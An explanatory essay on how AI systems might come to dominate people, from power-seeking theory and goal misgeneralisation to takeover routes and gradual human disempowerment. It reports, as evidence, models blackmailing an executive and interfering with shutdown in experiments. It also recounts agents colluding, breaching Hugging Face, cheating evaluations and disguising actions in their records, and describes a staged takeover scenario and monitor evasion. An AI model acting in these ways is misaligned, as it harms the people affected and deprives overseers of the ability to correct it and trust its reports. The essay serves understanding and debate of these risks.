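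In Tarsney's framework, each outcome gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is the machine's favourite. If an attempt to take over has a 90 per cent chance of success and leaves the machine with nothing when it fails, the attempt has an expected score of 0.9, whatever the goal is. A machine that expects 0.5 while people remain in charge will therefore do better by trying, while the coffee robot, which already has a 99 per cent chance of getting everything it wants, will do worse. The worrying goals are those that people would leave mostly unsatisfied, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible. Fewer goals are safe by this test as the machine's chance of success rises, so good behaviour from weak systems is limited evidence about how strong ones will behave.

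### Goals that come from training

Real goals come from training, so the objection Gallow set aside still needs an answer. Turner and colleagues concede that AI designers try to choose good goals, but reply that it may be hard to find one without a dangerous side. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks this reply needs much more support. Showing that AI will disempower humanity requires showing that machines will pursue power to a catastrophic degree, not just that power is useful or that they will pursue some of it. Thorstad would find more money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A machine with several goals could be restrained in the same way.

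There is plenty of evidence that training can produce goals nobody intended. Thorstad describes a simulated agent that was scored on how few dry tomato plants it could see and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys in a setting where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. The first agent's score was badly chosen, while the second agent learned the wrong goal from a reasonable score.

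Thorstad points out that both failures involve very simple systems and are a long way from wanting to rule the world. A machine that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would also be misaligned, but harmless. He also doubts that a language model would make the same kind of mistake. Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to speed up its trials. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would do this, and the reply was no, because the aim was to save lives and prevent suffering.

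GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that the model understands the instruction, but much weaker evidence of what a model would do if it had the means, since a con artist can also explain why fraud is wrong. Tarsney's position seems more reasonable. He is unsure whether giving machines the right goals will be hard, but argues that if they tend to seek power by default, developers can't be extremely confident before release that they have removed that tendency.

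Training also affects whether a system would seek power. Pretraining rewards predicting text, and extra resources or freedom from interference don't help with that. In reinforcement learning on long tasks, a system that scores well for finishing a month's work also scores well for anything that helps it finish, including getting more compute or working around an obstacle that a person put there. Developers can penalise the cases they notice. This worry doesn't depend on the random-goals argument, because the pressure comes from the task itself.

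### Habits learned from human writing

LeCun and Zador's argument has a gap that is specific to language models. Language models did not evolve by natural selection, but the humans who wrote their training text did. That text contains boardroom plots, palace coups, threats and flattery, along with a century of fiction about machines that rebel. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave English the word "robot", ends with robots almost wiping out humanity. A model that learns to continue such stories also learns how ambitious characters act, even if it has no ambition itself.

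Gender bias is a clear example of a human pattern appearing in a machine that has no sex. *Gender Bias and Stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Hadas Kotek, Rikker Dockum and David Sun, 2023) tested four models on sentences in which "he" or "she" could refer to either of two people with different jobs. The models were three to six times more likely to choose the job that matched the stereotype for that gender. They also often gave wrong explanations for their choices instead of pointing out that the sentence was ambiguous.

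Users also attribute gender to the machine. *ChatGPT Is More Likely to Be Perceived as Male than Female* (2023), by Jared Wong and Jin Kim, reported five studies with about 1,550 participants. People tended to think of ChatGPT as male, whether or not they had just seen it summarise a text or answer a question. The tendency could reverse when the researchers emphasised its ability to give emotional support.

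None of this shows that a model wants to dominate. A model that associates nurses with women has learned a fact about how people write, but that doesn't imply it has also absorbed male ambition. The studies of users may matter more for the route in which people hand over control. If people hear a confident machine as a knowledgeable man, or a comforting one as a caring woman, they may trust it for reasons unrelated to how good its advice is. Cashmore makes a similar point about the film *Ex Machina*, in which a programmer knows from the start that the robot Ava is a machine and becomes attracted to her anyway.

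The gender studies show that an AI can pick up human patterns without having a body, hormones or a childhood. It takes experiments to find out whether those patterns include scheming to stay in power.

### Blackmail and shutdown experiments

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested 16 leading models from several companies. The best-known scenario had a model manage email for a fictional firm. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. The researchers counted how often the model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

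| Model | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

These rates are too high to dismiss as occasional errors, but they don't measure how often models blackmail people in ordinary use. The researchers deliberately left the model few other ways to protect itself and placed the secret where the model was bound to find it. Critics called the scenario contrived, and Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

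A model that recognises a contrived scenario might also be playing along. But Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote beforehand that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. That counts against the idea that the model threatened people only because it thought nothing was at stake. It also means that a model may behave better in tests than elsewhere, which makes reassuring results harder to trust. Neither conclusion is certain, because what a model writes about its beliefs may not be what drives its behaviour.

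In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research gave models a series of simple tasks and let them know that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown, even when instructed not to. In some versions, the rate of interference reached 97 per cent.

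Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated an earlier version of this experiment and suggested that the models resisted because they had two conflicting instructions, one to finish the tasks and one to allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated clearly that allowing the shutdown came first, the models they tested stopped resisting. This counts against the idea that the models had developed a fear of death. It is less reassuring about machines like Russell's coffee robot, which had no fear of death either and disabled a person only because he was preventing it from completing its task.

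In the blackmail scenario, too, a threat could come from a drive to survive, from loyalty to an assigned task or from having learned how such stories usually continue. The experiments can't fully separate these causes. The cause makes little difference to the executive, but developers need to know it because each cause has a different remedy. Clearer instructions can settle a conflict between tasks, and different training examples might change how a model tends to continue the story. A drive that arose because power is useful for nearly any goal would be harder to remove, and these experiments don't show that one exists. They do refute the stronger claim that a machine without an evolutionary past will never act to protect itself.

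### Hinton's maternal instincts

Some people hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be kind of its own accord. Majid Rafizadeh, a political scientist who writes for Arab News, suggests that people who fear domination may be projecting from the only intelligence we know. He says that the most intelligent people he meets tend to be among the kindest, and asks whether a superintelligence might find cruelty and subjugation self-defeating. It might, but if intelligence doesn't supply a wish to dominate, as Pinker's distinction implies, it doesn't supply kindness either.

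At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" so that it would care about people even after it had far surpassed them. He argued that trying to keep superintelligent machines submissive won't work, because they will be cleverer than the people trying to control them. The only case he could think of in which a more intelligent being lets a less intelligent one control it was a mother with her baby. He admitted that he didn't know how to build such instincts technically.

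The proposal has an advantage over a penalty in the coffee robot's objective, because a penalty leaves the machine with a reason to look for ways around it, whereas a machine that cared about people would have no wish to get around its own concern for them. It might also refuse to let anyone change its desires, for the reason Gallow gives. The bias towards preserving goals would then benefit humanity, but if the developers had got the instinct slightly wrong, the same bias would make the error permanent.

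LeCun welcomed the general idea. He has long proposed building AI systems around fixed objectives, and he said two of these should be submission to humans and empathy. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford who spoke at the same conference, disagreed with Hinton's framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

Another difficulty is that maternal care evolved just as male rivalry did, because mothers who neglected their babies left fewer descendants. If a machine lacks the wish to dominate because it has no ancestors, it lacks maternal feeling for the same reason. Developers would have to create that feeling through the same imperfect training that taught an agent to put a bucket over its head. Human mothers also vary, and some harm their children.

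Li's objection would apply even if the training worked perfectly. A baby influences its mother by crying, but she decides where it lives, what it eats and when it sleeps, and the baby can't dismiss her. A machine with the same power over humanity would be a loving master, and it could become one without wanting to rule.

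## How a system could seize control

A machine with a motive to rule would still face people who own the data centres, command the armies and can cut the power. The usual account of how it might overcome them starts inside an AI company and has four steps:

1. AI systems do so much of the work of AI research that each generation speeds up the next.
2. One system, or a group of copies working together, pulls far ahead of everything else.
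3. The lead grows until no rival, government or army can match it. Bostrom calls this a decisive strategic advantage.
4. The system uses its advantage to stop anyone from correcting or replacing it.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts by how much of this chain of events they accept. One camp expects a runaway lead and thinks the system's owners will benefit from it. Another expects the same lead but doubts that anyone could control a system that far ahead. A third rejects the third step because it thinks AI will replace a lot of human work without giving anyone overwhelming military power.

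Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step isn't evidence for the next. For example, an AI system's ability to design better AI systems doesn't by itself give it a way to hold off an army.

### When AI research speeds itself up

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains why it might not. If each new idea is harder to find than the last, progress could slow down even with AI systems doing all the research. The paper therefore looks for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if people add no more researchers or chips.

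Progress in this model comes from more efficient algorithms, which reach the same ability with less compute. The acceleration sustains itself if:

r × s × c > 1

The return to research, r, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so r is about 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. The models' response to better algorithms, c, is the number of points they gain on this index when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient, which is about 6.5. The proportion by which research effort rises with each extra point is s. Nobody has measured s properly, but it has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

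Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate by comparing the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported with a rise of 16 points since February 2025. This gives a gain of about 9 per cent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), which is below the threshold. Fourfold is very likely an overestimate, which would make the true figure lower still. But 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and the researchers think the true value is rising.

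A loop this weak can still have a large effect. At 9 per cent a point, the product is about 0.56, so each improvement in algorithms eventually leads to another 0.56 times as large, and so on. The total levels off at about 2.3 times the original improvement (1/(1 − 0.56)). *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar threshold with a number like the one epidemiologists use for how many people each patient infects. Progress can be rapid while that number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration, so benchmark scores are an unreliable warning.

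### What Anthropic and OpenAI measured

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, and Anthropic said that AI could not yet design and build its own successor. A more relevant result, on judgement, comes from Anthropic's comparison of research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April, compared with 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025.

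Anthropic has set itself a warning line, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Its own assessments have met with some doubt. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the company's February case on the risks of automated research, and METR (2026) concluded that the evidence didn't adequately support it. One weakness was a small staff survey, since people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. In August, Anthropic said that it didn't believe its models had reached the line. It then gave METR 11 weeks inside the company to examine that claim, as Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

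CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's finding, published on 5 November, that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. That estimate implies that without AI's help, progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

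Anthropic may still have been right in August. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the interval for the benchmark trend as 1.5 to 2.8, and Rodriguez gives METR's range for the overall speed-up as 1.3 to 3. But the August claim is no longer a good guide to the position in December. METR's finding is weakest on the cause, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent and outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

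A new technique can also speed up progress without any feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. METR considered similar explanations for the speed-up at Anthropic, including new data and a wave of hiring. It thought these factors might explain why the speed-up started, but not why it lasted.

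OpenAI's figures for November are more mixed. The Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing code to run and serve models. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved.

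The company also asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their agents. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's people or 30 per cent of its compute. If 60 per cent of a team with agents can do as much as the whole team without them, the agents multiply the team's work by about 1.7. Staff at Anthropic told METR that their best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The companies, models and questions differ, but a gap this large is a reason not to use the higher number in Cunningham and colleagues' formula.

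OpenAI's overall progress doesn't show a jump like Anthropic's either. On its internal version of the Epoch index, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's specialists also said the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came mostly from people, although one credited an agent with suggesting important ones.

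OpenAI nevertheless classes GPT-6.2 Astra as its first released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, according to the official safety document that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The first step of the chain is therefore partly under way, but it still depends on human researchers. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without them.

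### Chips, power and experiments

A machine that thinks faster than human researchers still has to wait for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used a tenth of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If thinking and experiments each took half of a project's time, a machine that thought infinitely fast would only double the project's speed, and the speed of the next project would then depend entirely on the supply of chips.

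Better algorithms may also need more chips. There is evidence that many past improvements work best in very large models. In an extreme version of this pattern, ability stops rising once there is too little compute to use better algorithms. Adding compute takes electricity, money and permission to build data centres. Local opposition helped stop at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

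Progress might also speed up only in work that a computer can check, which could leave a system mediocre at the politics and military planning needed to seize control. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect science to advance unevenly too, with slower gains in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments.

They still expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years, mainly because of the difference in growth rates. Global research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while AI developers increase training compute about 4.5-fold and make training about three times as efficient. Improvements after pretraining add roughly another factor of three. Once AI does about as much thinking in total as people do, research could grow much faster than it does now, even if bottlenecks cancel much of the gain.

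AI can also loosen some of the limits by helping to design better chips or earning money to buy more. METR found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck that would slow Anthropic in the next year. That doesn't mean growth could continue for decades, but a seizure wouldn't require it to. Two years of rapid growth before chips ran out might be enough for one system to get far ahead.

### When a lead becomes decisive

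Amadori and colleagues describe a belief that once AI does most AI research, any gap between the leader and its rivals can only grow. Whether that's true depends on how ability grows. If it doubles every six months for everybody, a company six months behind always has half the leader's ability. But suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each one after that takes half as long as the last. After 22.5 months, the leader has doubled its ability four times, while a company six months behind is partway through its second doubling.

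A small lead therefore becomes decisive only if the acceleration sustains itself and rivals can't catch up by other means, such as hiring the leader's staff, copying its published ideas or stealing its models. The leading companies also look close at present. OpenAI and Anthropic both use agents heavily in their research, and systems from both contributed to landmark results in mathematics within a few months.

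That closeness offers only limited reassurance, because outsiders comparing released products could miss a widening lead. METR's study covered three internal Anthropic models that were better than any the public had seen. Rival systems are also a safeguard only if they work against each other, and two systems of equal strength might gain more by cooperating against the people supervising both.

A system with superior software would then have to gain power over people. Those who think this is possible point to AI-designed weapons, missile defences that could defeat a nuclear attack, and cyberattacks that could disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors have compared a country with a monopoly on superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But Cortés had very large numbers of local allies, so his victory is better evidence that an intruder can exploit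 divisions among people than that technology wins by itself.

The most direct evidence concerns hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines a model's cyber ability as "Critical" if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, essential systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI places GPT-6.2 Astra at this level.

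A system with that ability could do enormous damage without gaining the power to rule. Shutting down a country's power grid could also shut down the data centres the system runs on. Missile defences need factories, materials and years of testing, and a nuclear-armed country needs only a few surviving submarines to retaliate. To gain a decisive advantage, a system would have to solve all these problems before anyone noticed and responded, and nothing in the evidence from 2026 comes close to showing that a system can do that.

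### The breach of Hugging Face

The best evidence on how AI systems might act together against people's wishes comes from a July 2026 test of the hacking skills of OpenAI's agents. OpenAI used ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden item. The company intended the agents to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents made contact with each other and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

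METR found that most of the attacking agents seem to have been looking for information about the scoring. Early accounts, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, had reported that they broke in to steal solutions. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They had already worked out the answers by cheating, but believed that the scoring program would check how they got them. METR understands that OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so those answers could have passed.

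The agents organised themselves more than the investigators expected. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and others divided the work further. Some joined experiments that might make them fail their own task, because the results would help the group. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined in anyway. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined, an agent had disguised some of its actions in its own record. The disguised actions were small trials meant to fool the scoring program, but people would rely on the same records to find out what had happened.

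This is strong evidence that separate agents can form a large group, pursue a goal nobody gave them and tamper with the means of supervising them. It isn't evidence that they wanted to rule, because their aim was a passing score. Communication and concealment helped them get it, much as disabling a person helped Russell's coffee robot. Activity fell sharply after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish.

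The investigation had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, with so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to their own AI agents. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes their admission that these agents had "significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers". OpenAI could remove confidential details, though METR says it removed nothing else important to the conclusions. The investigation stopped at 13 July, so it can't rule out that OpenAI's agents later succeeded in altering records.

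The Decoder reports that agents at Anthropic had also escaped their test environments to cheat, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded to the July breach by slowing its frontier development while it strengthened its safeguards. To seize control, a system would have to prevent that kind of response.

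### From a hidden group to control of a company

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, thinks the breach was a large step towards such a seizure. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating that companies had reported six months earlier, in which single agents edited a test or looked up its answers.

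In Cotra's scenario, agents first keep a secret group of copies running inside an AI company. The group recruits newer and more capable models and weakens the company's security and monitoring. As the staff hand more work to AI, the group comes to control the company and the development of future systems. By then, governments and armed forces may depend on those systems, which could give the group access to weapons. Writing in August, Cotra expected agents to be capable of the first stage within about six months, but she didn't predict a takeover by then.

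On this route, the group takes over an organisation that people still fund and supply with chips, so it doesn't have to defeat armies from outside, which is a difficulty in the four-step chain. Rivals are also less of an obstacle, since a group that controlled one leading company might infiltrate others or make agreements with their systems.

Cotra's percentage is hard to interpret, however, because it describes how much worse the agents' behaviour had become in scale, cooperation, ambition and deception. All four could worsen without bringing the agents much closer to commanding an army. Her route also depends on several human failures in a row. One reader asked why OpenAI hadn't run the tests on machines with no connection to the internet or to each other. Such precautions could stop a secret group from forming, though companies would find them harder to apply to agents that do their everyday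 work.

Newer models would also have to side with the group. The ExploitGym agents had a common interest in beating the same scoring program, but agents doing unrelated jobs across a company might have none. Cotra found, though, that many agents helped the others even when doing so didn't help with their own task. It is also uncertain whether people would detect the group. The July agents made little effort to hide from people, but Cotra thinks they could easily have hidden if they had been trying to fool investigators. OpenAI's own tests suggest that hiding is getting easier. In some of them, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, as thezvi also reports.

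Even a group that controlled an AI company would depend on people to keep it running. Chips fail, cooling systems break down, and power stations need fuel and repairs. Robots can't yet do most of this work, so a system that killed or alienated its technicians would soon stop. This is a strong objection to stories in which a machine wipes out humanity overnight, but a weaker one to a machine that rules, because human rulers also depend on others. A dictator's engineers keep the power stations running because they need their wages, fear punishment or don't know whether anyone else would join a strike.

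A machine could use pay, threats and control of communications in the same way. But people who know the system needs them can bargain, and a strike by a few thousand specialists could stop it even if an army couldn't. To be a master in the full sense, the system would have to keep them from acting together for as long as it needed them. That would be much easier if companies and governments had already handed it most of their work and no longer knew how to manage without it.

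## How people could hand decisions over without being forced

People could also make a machine their ruler by repeatedly choosing its judgement over their own. Each choice might be sensible at the time, so nobody would see an obvious moment to stop.

Suppose a hospital has to decide whether each of 10,000 patients needs an operation. A machine gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time and a doctor 85 per cent. Their mistakes are independent, so the doctor is no more likely than usual to be wrong about a patient the machine gets wrong.

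| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 8,075 | 1,425 |
| Machine wrong | 425 | 75 |

The doctor and the machine disagree about 1,850 patients, or 18.5 per cent, and the machine is right about 1,425 of those, or 77 per cent. If the doctor overrode it in every disagreement, she would correct 425 mistakes and introduce 1,425 new ones. If she never overrode it, the hospital would keep its 95 per cent accuracy, but she would have no effect on the decisions.

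The doctor's and the machine's mistakes probably aren't independent, because a machine trained on doctors' records may get the same patients wrong as doctors do. Shared mistakes make overriding the machine look even worse. If the doctor was also wrong about every patient the machine got wrong, the machine would be right in all 1,000 of their disagreements. Even if they never got the same patient wrong, the machine would be right in 75 per cent of disagreements.

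The doctor can still improve on the machine by overriding it only when she feels surest. If she does so in 200 disagreements and is right in 140 of them, the hospital gets 80 more patients right than the machine would alone. But she has to examine every patient herself to do this, and learn afterwards who was right. The hospital would still pay for all her old work, and would gain less than one percentage point of accuracy.

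Some mistakes are also worse than others. Suppose that half the patients need the operation, that the machine and the doctor are each as accurate for those patients as for the rest, and that a missed operation does 1 unit of harm while an unnecessary one does 10. If the machine recommends operating and the doctor disagrees, there is a 23 per cent chance that the operation is unnecessary, so the expected harm of operating is 2.3 units. There is a 77 per cent chance that the patient needs it, so the expected harm of not operating is 0.77 units. The hospital should therefore follow the doctor even though she's probably wrong. This is a good argument for a human veto over drastic, irreversible actions, but the same reasoning favours the machine wherever failing to act is the worse mistake.

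Some decisions can't be checked against a correct answer. In *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it*, the philosopher John Gray points out that people disagree about whether rising divorce rates are a symptom of family breakdown or a sign of women's empowerment. He argues that more intelligence wouldn't settle this, because "conflicts of values are not technically soluble problems". A machine might predict the effects of legalising assisted dying very well, and people might also ask it to decide whether a country should legalise it, even though that decision can't be scored for accuracy.

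### The person who checks the machine

Organisations often promise that a person will review what a machine recommends. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than its accuracy justifies, weakens this safeguard. People follow bad advice despite evidence against it, and they overlook problems that the machine didn't flag. Psychologists found both errors in flight-simulator experiments in the 1990s, and medical researchers have since found them among doctors who read scans with a computer's help.

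In the hospital example, a doctor who judged every patient independently would notice 425 of the machine's 500 mistakes. If she judged only one patient in five and approved the rest, she would notice about 85. The problem wouldn't show in her record, because even a reviewer who approves everything is right 19 times out of 20. That is more often than she was right when she made the decisions herself.

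The bigger danger is that an update, an attack or a new kind of patient could reduce the machine's accuracy to 60 per cent. A reviewer who had stopped checking its answers might then approve them for months before anyone noticed.

### What Claude's users hand over

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how people defer to AI in everyday life, using 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One Claude model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest for three risks: that the user could form false beliefs, replace their moral judgement with the AI's, or let the AI make personal choices for them, such as how to end a relationship.

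Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Risk varied widely by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use.

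Some users asked Claude what to write to a partner, sent its words unchanged and came back for the next message. A few regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Both figures are probably too low, because a case counted only if the user revealed it to Claude in the same conversation.

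A small group of users called Claude "Master", asked its permission for routine decisions and described themselves as its servants. Some of this was role play, and other users told Claude to call them master instead. Claude wasn't their master in the sense used here, since they could end the conversation at any time.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. Developers use human ratings in training, so they could end up rewarding a model for encouraging people to depend on it. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the programs that score a model's answers during training, and found that it neither encouraged nor discouraged such behaviour much. Users' ratings were well below average when they had visibly acted against their values, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they didn't know they had been misled.

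Among conversations users rated, the risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was because the models had changed, more vulnerable people had started giving ratings, or users had become more willing to confide in Claude.

The study has important weaknesses. It covers one company's product, two of its four authors worked for that company at the time, and Claude did the rating. The ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95 per cent of test cases, but one level on a four-level scale can be the difference between moderate and severe. The researchers also looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether someone had consulted Claude about every decision for a year, which would be much stronger evidence of a handover than any single conversation.

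### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a piece of software called Diella would join his cabinet. It had begun as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, Rama said Diella would manage and award all public tenders and make them "100 per cent" free of corruption. The government didn't explain how people would supervise it or stop others from manipulating it.

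Diella's job turned out to be narrower than announced. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* reports that the government wouldn't leave procurement to Diella alone. The opposition called the appointment ridiculous and unconstitutional.

Rama argued for Diella on the grounds of impartiality rather than intelligence. He told The New York Times that technology has no friends, accepts no coffee and doesn't fear reprisals, whereas Albania is a country of cousins, where completely fair dealing is difficult. But the people who write the software's criteria, or choose which documents it receives, still have family ties. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, alleges that Diella was a smokescreen for embezzlement. Hasanaliaj (2026), in *Albania's AI Turn*, asks who is in charge when algorithms shape the state's decisions. A company that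 lost a tender would need to know this to complain to the right person.

The actress Anila Bisha sued the government over Diella, which has her face and voice. She had agreed to their use for the e-Albania assistant under a contract that ended on 31 December 2025, as Newsit.gr's *Αγωγή στον Ράμα κάνει η ηθοποιός πίσω από την ψηφιακή «υπουργό»* reports. The government called the case unreasonable but welcomed the chance to settle the matter in court. In March 2026, Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* reported that she wanted €1 million in compensation and that strangers now took her for a minister. A court in Tirana had refused to suspend Diella immediately but allowed the case to continue.

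Rama was still promoting Diella at the United Nations in September 2026. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports that he described its purpose as making public services more accessible and the state more accountable, which is much vaguer than awarding every tender. Diella illustrates how a politician can present a handover of power as a cure for human failings while leaving it unclear who makes the decisions. It is a poor example of a machine that rules, since a prime minister appointed it and people could still ask a court to suspend it.

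### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues consider what could happen if whole societies handed over their work and decisions in this way. They argue that institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions can't function without people. They say we tend to overlook this dependence because we have never seen a society without it.

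In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, which most of them earn by working. If machines did the work more cheaply, less of that money would reach people, and companies would have less reason to make things for them.

People might remain well off through investments or state benefits while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In a worse case, AI companies could bid up the price of land and energy until ordinary people couldn't afford necessities. This could happen even if people prospered at first. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise at first as machines take over some tasks, then collapse before machines can do everything.

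Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. The best evidence that this matters comes from states funded by oil, which can be less attentive to their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might be in the same position. It might also have machines that could predict protests, and automated forces that wouldn't refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

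Culture depends on people too, because ideas have needed human minds to spread. An ideology that destroys its followers tends to die out with them, but machines could keep one alive without any. A small early example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. People wrote about it, their articles became training data, and models from other companies can now take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

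Kulveit and colleagues argue that fixing one of these problems can make another worse. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then rely on the government for their living, and it would no longer need their taxes.

Competition could lead people to hand decisions to machines even if no machine wanted power. A company that insists on human managers may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps human generals may fear a neighbour whose AI systems make military decisions faster. Each AI system could do exactly what its owner asked while people as a whole lost influence, so making individual systems obedient would not be enough to prevent that loss.

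### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account describes plenty of feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, and so shows society sliding towards disaster without serious resistance. He compares people's expectations of AI to a bank run, in which customers who believe the bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Similarly, fear of losing power to AI could produce political movements and major conflicts long before any machine was capable of ruling.

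Opposition to AI is already having some effect. In early 2026, local campaigns helped to stop several data-centre projects. The criticism is slightly unfair, though, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance. They expect it to fail because those who refuse to use AI fall behind those who use it, and because companies can spend their growing profits on influencing politicians and public opinion. The disagreement is largely about timing. A strike works while the employer still needs the workers, so people have far more power if they resist before machines can replace them.

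*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online reply, rates these risks lower, guessing that they are a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also suggests that people could deal with the problems as they appear, whereas they might notice a takeover too late. That is plausible for a problem such as unemployment, which governments measure every month, but less so for a reviewer's fading attention, because almost nobody measures it.

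According to the same reply, a handover might not be bad, because people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and refusing to let aligned AI decide could be a grave mistake. But that depends on whom the AI is aligned with. A system that served a ministry would not necessarily help citizens limit the ministry's power. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that the solution is corrigibility, which roughly means that a system lets people correct it. That would help if the people entitled to correct the system also wanted to return power to everyone else.

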